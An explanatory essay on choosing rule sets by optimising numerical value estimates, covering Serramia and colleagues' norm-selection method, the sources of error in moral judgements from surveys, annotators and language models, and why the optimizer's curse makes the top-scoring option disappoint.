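# Choosing rule sets from imperfect value estimates, and why the results disappoint

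## How a set of rules is chosen by calculation

Value-aligned norm selection uses calculation to decide which rules a group should adopt. A decision maker starts with a list of candidate rules and a ranking of moral values, scores each rule by how well it serves those values, and passes the scores to an optimisation program. The program returns the permitted combination of rules with the highest total score. The idea comes from research on multi-agent systems, where people build societies of software agents and need rules to stop the agents from interfering with one another. A town council could use the same mathematics to choose among residents' proposals.

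The value estimates come from human or machine judgements, which contain errors. A program that treats the estimates as correct tends to pick rules with overestimated values, so the chosen set tends to turn out worse than its score indicates. How much worse depends partly on how the score is calculated.

### From judgements to a score

*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia et al., 2023) gives the method in full. It defines a norm as a statement that an action is obligatory, permitted or prohibited in a given situation, for example that anyone who finds litter in their way must clean it up. A norm system is any subset of the candidate norms. Two norms are incompatible if, for example, one permits what the other prohibits. Two norms are redundant if one generalises the other, as when a duty to clean up all the litter one sees already covers the litter in one's way. A norm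 system is sound if it contains no incompatible or redundant pairs. The decision maker supplies the candidate norms and marks which pairs are incompatible or redundant.

The method represents each moral value v by two value judgements about every action a, each a number from −1 to 1. The first, α⁺(v, a), is how praiseworthy it is to perform the action according to v, and the second, α⁻(v, a), is how praiseworthy it is to skip it. Negative numbers indicate blame. The product of the two must not be positive, so no action can be praiseworthy both to perform and to skip. Either number can be zero, so an action can be praiseworthy to perform without being blameworthy to skip.

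The next step turns judgements of actions into a degree of promotion, π(v, n), which measures how far norm n promotes value v. Serramia and colleagues first state what any such function should respect. If an action is neutral by some value, norms about it are neutral too. Obliging or permitting a praiseworthy action must not count against the value, and prohibiting it must not count in favour. They then propose a linear function that meets these conditions:

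- for an obligation, π = (α⁺ − α⁻) / 2
- for a permission, π = ε × (α⁺ − α⁻) / 2
- for a prohibition, π = −(α⁺ − α⁻) / 2

The decision maker sets the permission factor ε between 0 and 1. At 0, permissions have no weight, and at 1, permitting a good action counts as much as requiring it. The choice of ε expresses a preference for lighter or heavier regulation, so no measurement could determine it.

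The ranking of values also has to be converted into numbers, which the paper calls relevance, r(v). No conversion is uniquely correct. Serramia and colleagues offer one that gives the lowest rank a relevance of 1 and every higher rank 1 plus the sum of the relevances of all the ranks below it. Four values in strict order therefore get 1, 2, 4 and 8, and a norm that fully promotes the top value while fully demoting the other three still scores +1.

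The alignment score of a norm system Ω adds everything up:

va(Ω) = Σ π(v, n) × r(v), summed over all norms n in Ω and all values v

The task is to find the sound norm system with the highest score. Serramia and colleagues write it as a binary integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns can only be 0 or 1. Each candidate norm i gets a variable xᵢ, equal to 1 if the norm is in force:

maximise Σ xᵢ × va({nᵢ}), subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for every incompatible or redundant pair

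Without the constraints, the best choice would be every norm with a positive score. The constraints make the problem hard because taking one norm can mean giving up several others whose combined score is larger. Standard solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi handle problems of this form. They are exact optimisers, so if run to completion they are guaranteed to find the permitted set with the highest estimated score, whereas an approximate search might stop at a set with a lower one.

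### Litter in the road

The paper's running example is a small game in which agents travel between two points and find garbage blocking their way. They can kick it aside or carry it to a bin. The two values are civility and timeliness. Civility ranks higher, so its relevance is 2 and that of timeliness is 1. The permission factor is 1, and there are three candidate norms.

| Norm | Civility (α⁺, α⁻) | Timeliness (α⁺, α⁻) | Promotion of civility | Promotion of timeliness | Score |
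|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must clean litter in one's way | 0.8, 0 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Must clean all litter one sees | 1, 0 | −1, 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| May kick litter aside | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

For the duty to clean litter in one's way, promotion of civility is (0.8 − 0) / 2 = 0.4 and promotion of timeliness is (−0.5 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.5. Weighting these by relevance and adding them gives 2 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.3.

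Any two of the three norms are incompatible or redundant, so at most one can be in force. The solver maximises 0.3x₁ + 0x₂ − x₃ and picks the duty to clean litter in one's way. The wider duty improves civility slightly more but reduces timeliness twice as much, so its two weighted effects cancel. Permission to kick improves timeliness as much as any norm can, but it loses because civility counts double. If the ranking were reversed so that timeliness counted double, the scores would be −0.6, −1.5 and 1, and the solver would pick permission to kick.

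### Three countries and two questions of law

Serramia and colleagues tried the method on real data from the European Values Study, a survey repeated every nine years since 1981. They took the 2017 round for Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic and imagined a policy maker in each country deciding on adoption by homosexual couples and on divorce when justified. The candidates were a permission and a prohibition for each action, four norms in all. They left out obligations, since nobody would seriously propose making either action compulsory, and set ε to 1.

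The two values were religion and permissiveness. The share of respondents who called religion important in their lives became the relevance of religion, and the remaining share became the relevance of permissiveness. The judgements came from two other questions. One asked how far people agreed that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 5. The formula −(x − 3) / 2 turns an answer x into a number between −1 and 1. The other asked whether divorce can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and there the formula is (x − 5.5) / 4.5. The averaged answers of religious respondents served as the judgements of the value religion, and those of non-religious respondents as the judgements of permissiveness. (Whether an opinion about parenting measures the praiseworthiness of adoption is open to question.)

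The survey did not measure the merit of *not* adopting or *not* divorcing, so the authors assumed that α⁻ is the negative of α⁺. The promotion of a permission then equals α⁺. They say that setting α⁻ to 0 would make no significant difference here, which agrees with the formula, since every score would halve and no sign would change.

| Country | Relevance (religion, permissiveness) | Adoption judged by each | Divorce judged by each | Score of permitting adoption | Score of permitting divorce | Norms chosen |
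|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.31, 0.69 | 0.44, 0.61 | 0.56, 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.70 | Permit both |
| Albania | 0.72, 0.28 | −0.64, −0.58 | −0.33, −0.18 | −0.62 | −0.29 | Prohibit both |
| Czech Republic | 0.22, 0.78 | −0.09, 0.12 | 0.01, 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.25 | Permit both |

Each prohibition scores exactly the negative of the matching permission, so the sign of the permission's score settles the matter.

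Serramia and colleagues conclude from this that a ranking of values does not provide enough information. Swedes and Czechs rank the two values the same way but mean quite different things by religion. Religious Swedes even judge both actions more favourably than non-religious Albanians do. The conclusion seems right, and it is a good reason to ask people how they judge actions as well as how they rank values.

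The Czech score for adoption is only 0.07, but it produces the same recommendation as the Swedish score of 0.56, and the output does not show the difference. If non-religious Czechs had answered, on average, about a fifth of a step less favourably on the five-point scale, the score would have dropped below zero and the solver would have returned a prohibition.

### What the solver does with an error

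Substituting the promotion function into the score shows how errors travel. Write s for the norm's type, with s = 1 for an obligation, ε for a permission and −1 for a prohibition. The score of a single norm on action a is then

va({n}) = (s / 2) × Σ r(v) × (α⁺(v, a) − α⁻(v, a)), summed over the values v

The score is linear in the judgements because they are only added, subtracted and multiplied by fixed weights. An error of size e in one judgement therefore raises or lowers the norm's score by r(v) × e / 2 (times ε for a permission), regardless of the other judgements. In the litter example, rating the cleaning of litter in one's way 0.1 higher for civility adds 0.1 to the score of that duty.

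Errors about highly ranked values affect the score more. With four values in strict order, an error about the top one moves the score eight times as far as the same error about the bottom one. One error can also affect the scores of several norms. Overrating an action raises the scores for obliging and permitting it, and lowers the score for prohibiting it. In the survey illustration the effect doubles, because α⁻ was not measured separately and any error in α⁺ reappears in α⁻ with the opposite sign.

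The value estimate of a norm system is the score computed from the judgements at hand, and its true value is the score that error-free judgements would give. Because the score is linear in the judgements, if their errors average out to zero, so does the error in the value estimate of a norm system fixed in advance. The solver, however, compares all the sound norm systems by their value estimates and returns the one with the highest. The program has no term for uncertainty, so it treats a judgement of 0.3 that averages a thousand survey answers the same as a judgement of 0.3 that one official guessed, and it selects the leading system whether the lead is 0.001 or 1.

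### Other ways to do the calculation

The 2023 method is the latest in a line of work by overlapping groups of researchers. Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues first posed norm selection as an optimisation problem with pairwise constraints in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017). Their basic aim was to represent as many of the proposed norms as possible, with cost and moral values as further criteria.

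A year later, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) developed the version with values and tested it at scale in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*. Their linear program maximises a weighted sum of three normalised quantities: how many norms the chosen set represents, how little it costs within a fixed budget, and how well it supports the ranked values. The decision maker directly rates each norm's support for each value from −1 to 1, and these ratings are not derived from judgements of actions.

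They also proved the selection problem NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of norms. This hardly mattered in practice. Across 27,000 generated problems without values, the hardest configurations took on average 1.6 seconds for 500 norms, 7 seconds for 1,000 and 280 seconds for 5,000. Adding values changed the times only modestly. Finding the top-scoring set is therefore practical at any size a legislature is likely to need, and computing time does little to stop people from optimising inaccurate value estimates.

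Some of the same researchers later proposed a method that doesn't ask the decision maker for numbers. In *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) warn that converting qualitative information into numerical data can introduce errors and biases. Their method asks only whether each norm promotes each value and how the values rank. It sorts the norms into ranked classes by the values they promote, then compares norm systems lexicographically, so the system with more norms from the top class wins and lower classes only break ties.

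Their example is an airport border with seven candidate norms. One lets everybody cross freely and promotes free movement. The other six require documents, security checks or customs forms, and promote safety. The free-crossing norm is incompatible with all the others. If the society ranks free movement above safety, the 2018 method gives free movement a utility of 2 and safety a utility of 1. Three compatible safety norms then total 3, so the method chooses them over free crossing, contrary to the society's ranking. The qualitative method picks free crossing. It also ends in a linear program, but the weights only encode the ranking. The free-crossing norm gets 7 and each of the others gets 1, so all six together could not outweigh it.

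In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar later attributed the problem to adding up the norms' utilities. Several "mediocre" norms, each with a small positive utility, can together displace one norm that promotes the most preferred values. The 2023 score is also a sum, so it has the same property.

The qualitative method covers only promotion, with demotion left to future work. It is also still vulnerable to error. A norm wrongly marked as promoting the top value takes precedence over all the norms in the lower classes combined, so a single mistake usually does more harm than it would under the additive score.

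Other methods evaluate norms by their expected effects instead of by direct judgement. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, object that the earlier methods take a norm's support for a value as an input without justifying it. In their approach, the designer translates each value into a measurable feature of society. A simulation then measures how far a given set of norms produces that feature.

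The example is a toy tax system with 200 agents, ten of whom try to evade payment. The norms' adjustable settings are the tax rates and redistribution shares for five wealth groups, the chance of catching an evader, and the fine. Equality is 1 minus twice the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Fairness depends on the share of evaders who end up in the poorest group. A norm system's score is its average result over 500 simulated runs of ten steps each. A genetic algorithm searches for high-scoring settings by repeatedly recombining the best candidates found so far.

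The genetic algorithm's best settings for equality scored 0.95 out of a possible 1, and its best settings for fairness scored 0.93. But the equality settings scored −0.28 on fairness, with most evaders among the richest agents. When Montes and Sierra optimised a combined measure that rewards both values, the best score was 0.66, with equality at 0.71 and fairness at 0.88. Simulation lets people inspect the reasons for a score, which a bare judgement does not. But the method still selects on estimates, and simulation adds noise to them because each score is an average over random runs. The genetic algorithm is also not guaranteed to find the best settings.

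Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) reused the tax example in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, but kept the values separate instead of merging them into one number. Their evolutionary search looks for the Pareto front, the set of solutions in which alignment with one value can't be improved without reducing alignment with another. The agents then vote on which solution to adopt. They ran the search with two values and with five. The three added values were the interests of particular wealth groups, such as a low tax rate for the poorest.

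In the two-value case, one solution reached 0.80 on fairness and 0.86 on equality, which Riad and colleagues present as better than the single-value results of Montes and Sierra. The comparison is doubtful because the printed solution's catch rate of 92 per cent exceeds the paper's own cap of 50 per cent, unless the printed figures are fractions of each permitted range. The vote is also less meaningful than it sounds, because each simulated citizen picks at random which norm to care about.

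### Who would use it, and what its authors concede

The intended user is a policy maker or platform designer who has the authority to enact rules and more proposals than a committee can weigh. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues point to Madrid's participation portal, which then held more than two thousand local proposals. In their 2018 paper, Serramia and colleagues point to Parlement et Citoyens, a website where French citizens help draft laws. By November 2017 it had completed 11 consultations and collected 1,411 proposed articles. The 2023 paper adds participatory budgeting and the moderation of online communities. These are suggested uses, and the tests themselves used generated problems, survey data and toy societies.

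Serramia and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. It assumes that the decision maker already knows the society's values and how they rank, and eliciting those is an open problem. It also chooses from a given list of candidates, so it cannot propose new norms, and where norms emerge on their own it can only measure them. *Value-aligned AI* adds that every candidate should be acceptable on its own, which leaves the screening to people. For simulation-based search, Montes and Sierra have yet to work out how the computation required grows with the size of the society, and Riad and colleagues note that their model handles only a small, fixed set of norms.

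Serramia and colleagues call their approach inherently utilitarian and concede that it may be impossible to quantify how good a norm is for a value. This concession matters most for the quality of the result. The solver still requires two such numbers for every pairing of a value with an action. If each of the 1,411 French proposals regulated a different action and the government ranked five values, somebody would have to supply 14,110 judgements.

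## What a value estimate can get wrong

An official supplying those 14,110 numbers would need to know what each one should match. Suppose one proposal would permit music in the town park after ten at night, and the official must judge late music by the value of consideration for others. A survey of 200 residents gives an average of −0.2. That could be too high or too low, depending on what the number is meant to estimate.

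### Three candidates for the true value

The number could be an estimate of the population's view, the average answer all residents would give if asked. Error is then any difference between the survey result and that average. If the average is −0.3, the survey's estimate for late music is 0.1 too high.

It could instead estimate residents' reflective judgement, meaning what they would say once they knew the facts and had thought the matter through. Philosophers often call this process reflective equilibrium. A person works back and forth between judgements about cases and general principles, revising either until they fit together. Suppose residents who learned that no house stands within earshot would settle on an average of 0.1. In that case the survey underrated late music by 0.3, and a perfect census would have been even further off. Under this definition, haste, tiredness and ignorance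 are sources of error even when everybody shares them.

Finally, a value estimate could be an estimate of what is in fact right. The whole town could then be wrong after any amount of reflection, as whole societies were about slavery. This reading requires moral questions to have correct answers, and people who doubt that they do can use one of the other readings. Nobody can look up the correct number, so no survey can measure the error, but contradictions can prove that some error exists. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022) that two incompatible judgements of the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct.

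The true value of a norm is undefined until somebody picks a target, such as the population's view, reflective judgement, or what is right. The same survey can overrate a norm by one target and underrate it by another. A larger random sample reliably brings the estimate closer to the population's view. It brings the estimate closer to reflective judgement only as far as quick answers resemble considered ones, and closer to what is right only as far as the population is right. The population's view is the easiest target to measure, but reflective judgement is probably closer to what a public authority wants, since people have to live with a rule long after they answer the questionnaire.

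A value estimate can be wrong even if every resident is an infallible authority on their own values, because the solver works on numbers derived from residents' statements by sampling, coding, averaging and weighting, and each of those steps can go wrong. The statements can also be unreliable. People often give incompatible answers a few days apart without having learned anything, so at least one of those answers does not express a settled view. Some people would object that nobody else has the standing to correct a resident who says that late music is inconsiderate, and that an official who enters 0.8 is setting a priority, not measuring anything. This is true if "true value" just means whatever the official typed. The chosen rules could then never disappoint, but their score wouldn't show how well they suit anyone else, or the same official a week later.

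### Disagreement between people

Two residents who answer 0.8 and −0.8 may both be reporting their views accurately. At least one of them is mistaken about what is right, but the gap between their answers is not evidence of error in the estimate of the population's view. Researchers have to ask the same people the same question more than once to tell disagreement from error.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people make the same choices about kidney transplants when asked again. Participants saw pairs of fictional patients and chose which one should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how many people depended on them. Each session had 60 questions, and participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session,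 with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. The analysis covers 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

For one pair of patients in the second study, the answers split 53 to 47 per cent. Asking each person only once would not have shown whether people disagreed or were guessing. The repeats show that they mostly disagreed. On average, each person gave their more frequent answer 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 59 per cent if they had tossed a coin for each of 20 repeats.

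An average can hide disagreement. A town where half the residents answer 1 and half answer −1 has an average of 0, the same as a town where nobody cares. *Value Kaleidoscope*, an earlier project that *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) cites, found that AI systems trained to average over preferences erase morally relevant differences between people. This can happen even when every measurement is perfect, so better measurement can't fix it. Whether averaging is a fair way to combine opposed views is a moral question.

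### Errors that more answers reduce

Sampling noise is the error that comes from asking only some people. In the evenly divided town, the average from a random sample of 100 residents has a standard error of 0.1, so about one survey in six would give an average above 0.1 when the true average is 0. Surveying more people reduces this error, but halving it takes four times as many respondents.

Enlarging a sample makes an estimate more accurate only if the sample is random. Of the 288 participants in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's analysis, 201 were women and 95 per cent were UK nationals. Recruiting more people in the same way would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be for the wrong population.

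Instability is noise in one person's answers to the same question. In the second kidney study, between 12 and 14 per cent of the answers to each controversial pair differed from the person's usual choice, compared with 1 per cent or less for the uncontroversial pairs. The paper's abstract gives a wider range for controversial cases, 10 to 18 per cent. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six repeated pairs.

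Carelessness is a poor explanation for the unstable answers. Participants had to confirm each choice and changed it less than 2 per cent of the time, and the unusual answers took longer than the usual ones. To measure how close each decision was, Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave to each feature, then calculated how far apart the two patients were by those weights. On the controversial pairs, answers were less stable when this gap was smaller (the correlation between gap and stability was 0.43).

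*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by many of the same researchers, found instability of a similar size. It followed 404 people through three to five sessions, and they changed their answers to repeated kidney questions 6 to 20 per cent of the time. The study began with 1,410 people. If those who stayed were more careful than those who left, the true figure is higher.

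Ratings on a scale also change when people are asked again, and they are closer to what norm selection needs. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people to rate the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma an agent could sacrifice one person to save five, and the seven-point scale ran from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66. If people's settled views did not change between the two sessions, about a third of the variance in the ratings was noise. Roughly half the ratings changed, by 1.93 points on average, which is 0.64 on the scale from −1 to 1. Fourteen per cent crossed the midpoint, from approval to disapproval or the reverse.

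People's judgments about dilemmas that involve killing one to save five are about as stable over time as their answers to other moral questionnaires. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list retest correlations for other moral questionnaires that range from 0.44 to 0.82. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren compared dilemmas directly with two questionnaires about general moral statements and found all three about equally stable.

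If people changed their answers because they had thought things over, the later answers would be better estimates of reflective judgement, and treating the change as noise would be a mistake. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by inviting everyone back for a third round. A reasoned change of mind ought to last, but people who had changed a rating once were more likely to change again. Only about 17 per cent of the changed ratings came from participants who said they had changed their minds through thought or discussion.

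Keswani and colleagues describe 147 fairly consistent participants who relied increasingly on the one feature they considered most important. This could be fatigue, which a policy maker should ignore, or a preference taking shape, which a policy maker should respect, and there is no way to tell which from the choices alone. Keswani and colleagues also object to calling instability random, because it rises with the difficulty of the question. But difficulty predicts how much people waver, not in which direction, so most of the wavering should still cancel out when many answers are averaged.

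Some of the error in people's answers will not cancel out. A person whose settled view is at the top of the scale can only err downwards, and yes-or-no questions have the same problem. If 70 per cent of people favour an option and everybody gives the opposite of their real view 12 per cent of the time, the survey will report about 65 per cent, however many people take part.

Views also change over longer periods. *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide*, a study of college students, found correlations of 0.52 and 0.53 between freshman and senior year for two measures of moral decision-making. An estimate that was accurate when it was made can therefore become out of date while the rule it supported is still in force.

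### Turning answers into numbers

An error in converting answers to numbers affects every respondent in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. For example, the formula for the European survey's ten-point question about divorce puts neutrality at 5.5, an answer that nobody can give. If a respondent picks 5 because they think it is the middle of the scale, the formula converts their answer to −0.11, a mild condemnation. The average judgement of religious Czechs on that question was 0.01, so a few such misreadings could make it positive or negative.

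Value judgements can also depend on the type of question. Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, ran six studies with 719 people in total and found that which of two actions people judge more moral can change between ways of asking that ought to be equivalent. The value judgements in norm selection are ratings of single actions, but the solver uses them to make comparisons. If people would rank the same actions differently side by side, it is unclear which answer the official should enter.

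A mismatch of this kind can arise even when neither question is biased. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) looks at experiments in which the share of people who choose the safer of two lotteries differs from the share whose stated valuations favour it. It calls these inconsistencies "apparent". Noise pulls lopsided shares towards one half, so if one task is noisier than the other, the two can give different results even though people's preferences are the same.

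### Getting the ranking wrong

Asking people to rank abstract values is awkward, so several research groups try to infer the ranking from behaviour. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the problem into learning what each value means in a given domain, for example from questionnaires, and inferring from a person's choices how much weight they give each value.

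A value estimate can fit people's choices well and still get the weights badly wrong. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) used data on 388 people in Switzerland, who each made nine choices between two train routes, and assumed that they cared about time, cost and comfort. A single set of weights for everybody reproduced 80.7 per cent of the choices, but it put practically all the weight on comfort.

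The likely reason is that comfort was loosely defined. A route counted as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28 per cent of cases where one route had fewer changes but the other had more frequent trains, the definition did not constrain how the model ranked them for comfort, so "comfort" could absorb the effects of the other two values. Ten runs from different starting points gave almost exactly the same weights, so averaging them would not help.

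Allowing three groups with different weights raised the fit to 84.5 per cent and gave more believable results. About 262 people put comfort first, 88 put time first and 38 put cost first. A transport authority that relied on the single set of weights would have concluded that price did not matter to anybody.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to sequences of decisions and tested it on simulated agents, whose real weights the researchers knew because they had set them. In a firefighting simulation, the learned value systems matched 97 per cent of the agents' preferences. In a driving simulation with three values, they matched 91 per cent, but the learned meaning of comfort agreed with the agents' own comparisons only 75 per cent of the time. A value can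 therefore be poorly learned even when the overall fit is good. The method also assumes that a society nearly agrees on what its values mean and differs mainly in the weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give medicine as an example where this holds. The assumption looks less safe for a value like religion, which meant quite different things to religious people in Sweden and Albania.

### Using the wrong promotion function

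The score can be wrong even when the judgements and the ranking are perfect, because the formula that combines them may misrepresent how norms serve values. The linear promotion function depends only on the type of norm and the merit of the action, so an obligation gets the same score whether everybody obeys it or everybody ignores it.

Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, propose a different measure of how well a norm aligns with a value. They model the world as a set of states, trace the paths that the norm makes possible, and average how much each step improves or worsens the state according to that value. In their example, a self-driving car follows either "always drive slow" or "drive fast when safe". Slow driving keeps the car in the safe state, so nothing changes and the norm's alignment with safety is 0. Fast driving can lead to an unsafe state and then an accident,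 so that norm's alignment is about −0.22.

Both approaches favour slow driving on safety, but they can disagree when a second value is added. If driving slowly is fully praiseworthy and not doing so is fully blameworthy, the linear function gives an obligation to drive slowly a promotion of 1 for safety. Suppose the obligation scores −0.5 for efficiency and the two values have equal weight. The total is 0.5 with the linear function and −0.5 with the path-based measure, so a solver would adopt the obligation under the first and reject it under the second.

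The dispute is about whether a rule deserves credit for preserving something good or only for improving things, which survey data would not settle. The path-based measure is not clearly better either. Barez and Torr treat all paths as equally likely for simplicity, have not tested the measure empirically, and say it overlooks uncertainty about people's preferences.

### Exaggeration

People who know that their answers will affect the rules have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose residents rate late music from −1 to 1, and 60 mildly favour it at 0.2 each while 40 strongly object at −0.8 each. Honest answers average −0.2. If everybody exaggerates to the end of the scale, the average becomes +0.2 and the recommendation flips. This happens because the mild majority has more room to exaggerate, so the average no longer reflects how strongly people feel, only how many are on each side.

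Averaging does not remove deliberate exaggeration, and retesting cannot detect it, because someone set on exaggerating gives the same answer every time. The kidney studies probably contain little of it, since the patients were fictional and participants had nothing to gain. Answers from a real consultation could be just as stable on retesting but much less accurate.

### Annotators and language models

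A policy maker could also give the job to trained annotators or a language model. Annotators agree only moderately on moral labels. In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), three people sorted 90 short phrases about values into moral categories. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.40 to 0.52 for pairs of people and from 0.42 to 0.63 for each person paired with a language model acting as judge.

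On this task, the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The paper argues that such disagreements largely average out over the hundreds of phrases behind each of its results. That is reasonable for scattered mistakes, but if the model tended to confuse one category with another, averaging would not remove that error.

Asking a model to weigh values against one another is harder. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of moral violations, such as a breach of loyalty and a breach of fairness, and asked which was worse. They read the answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the first word of its reply. They presented the pairs to each model at six levels of severity and in both orders, which made 60 sets of choices.

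A single ranking of the values fitted 36 of the 60 sets, if fitting means only that the model leaned towards the higher-ranked violation in every pair. Only 8 sets fitted when each choice had to have at least 90 per cent probability. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, physical care fell from the top of Grok's ranking to second from the bottom. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest of the five models. All five answered without reasoning first, and models that reason may do better.

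When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, a clear ranking appeared for four of the five models, with physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking matched none of the individual sets that went into the average. They call it an artefact of averaging. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes that other researchers recommend averaging over question formats, but warns that a value difference cannot be interpreted if an equivalent format would reverse it.

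The two positions are compatible if the purpose is clear. Averaging over both orders cancels a habit of picking whichever option comes first, but a consistent average isn't evidence that the model has stable values. Somebody who only wants to estimate the population's view doesn't need the model to have stable values, as long as its average matches people's answers. Here it matched at the top and bottom of the ranking, since most people in an earlier human study also put physical care first and loyalty last.

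Even so, models match people's judgments least dependably in complex cases, where a match would be most useful. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports from earlier evaluations that models mirror human preferences in clear cases but show uncertainty or exaggerated biases in complex ones. Models' judgments can also change with the wording. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of everyday conflicts from an online forum in which, in nearly half the cases, models sided with one party or the other depending on who was telling the story.

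Rephrasing the question and averaging the answers can reduce errors that depend on the wording, but it can't remove a confusion built into the model. *Value Entanglement* (2026) finds that some language models conflate different kinds of good, and its tests include ratings of how moral an action is and how grammatical a sentence is. If grammar affected a model's moral ratings, the model would consistently underrate proposals from residents who write badly.

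## Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose a town removed every systematic error from its value judgements, so that only noise remained and each rule's estimate was right on average. The rule with the highest estimate would still tend to be worth less than its estimate, simply because it was chosen for having the highest one. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it occurs even when the estimates are unbiased.

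### The proof for a single choice

Suppose a council must pick one of several candidate rules, each setting a different closing time for music in the park. Each rule has an unknown true value v and a survey estimate v̂. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the survey, the average of each rule's v̂ would equal its v. The "best" rule is the one with the highest true value, and the "chosen" rule is the one with the highest estimate. Noise in the survey can change which rule is chosen from one repetition to the next, but the best rule stays the same.

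The proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) has three steps. E[ ] is the average over repeated surveys.

- v(chosen) ≤ v(best), because no rule is truly better than the best one.
- v(best) = E[v̂(best)], because the estimate of the best rule is unbiased.
- E[v̂(best)] ≤ E[v̂(chosen)], because in every survey the chosen rule has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the best rule.

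The average true value of the chosen rule is therefore at most its average estimate, so the expected disappointment, E[v̂(chosen) − v(chosen)], cannot be negative. This holds for any distribution of errors, even if they are correlated. The estimates of all the inferior rules can also be biased, because the proof only requires the estimate of the best rule to be unbiased.

The highest estimate can be too high on average even when every estimate is unbiased. The estimate for an 11 p.m. closing time is right on average over all possible surveys. But the council adopts that closing time only when it comes out on top, which happens disproportionately in surveys where its estimate is too high.

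*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that, exact ties aside, the expected disappointment is positive unless the council is certain to choose the best rule.

### Overstatement and regret

A disappointing score can mean that the council chose the wrong rule, or only that it expected too much of the right one. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the two. They study companies that test several versions of something and then adopt the version with the best result. Their identity, with the terms rearranged, is

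v̂(chosen) − v(chosen) = [v̂(chosen) − v(best)] + [v(best) − v(chosen)]

The left side is post-decision disappointment, which they call the "selective" winner's curse. The first bracket is the "global" winner's curse, the amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the value of the best option. The second bracket is regret.

Suppose closing times of 10 p.m., 11 p.m. and midnight have true values of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10, and the survey estimates them at 0.28, 0.40 and 0.05. The council chooses 11 p.m., expects 0.40 and gets 0.25, a disappointment of 0.15. Residents lose only 0.05 of that, the regret, because 10 p.m. would have given them 0.30. The other 0.10 is overstatement, because no rule on the list is worth more than 0.30.

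Regret is never negative, but the overstatement can be in a particular survey if all the leading estimates happen to be low. The last two steps of the proof show that the overstatement is not negative on average.

### How large the disappointment is

The size depends on the noise, the number of options and how far apart their true values are. The simplest case has equal true values and independent, normally distributed errors. The highest of n estimates falls below some level only if all n of them do. If each has probability F of falling below it, the probability for the highest is Fⁿ. Averaging over that distribution gives the expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the estimates:

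| Number of options | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If each rule's score has a standard error of 0.1, a council that picks the highest-scoring of ten equally good rules will overestimate that rule's value by 0.15 on average. That is about twice the score of 0.07 that led the solver to permit adoption in the Czech example. The overestimate grows with the number of options, but going from 10 options to 100 adds less than going from 1 to 10.

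Smith and Winkler call equal true values "in a sense, the worst possible case". It is the worst case for disappointment, but the council's regret is zero because every rule on the list is equally good.

They also looked at three options with evenly spaced true values, but the paper's figures for this case were wrong. After Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out the mistake, they replaced the figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The spacings and disappointments below are again in standard deviations of the estimates, and the last column is the corrected figure minus the original one.

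| Spacing | Chance of choosing the best option | Disappointment, as printed | Disappointment, corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
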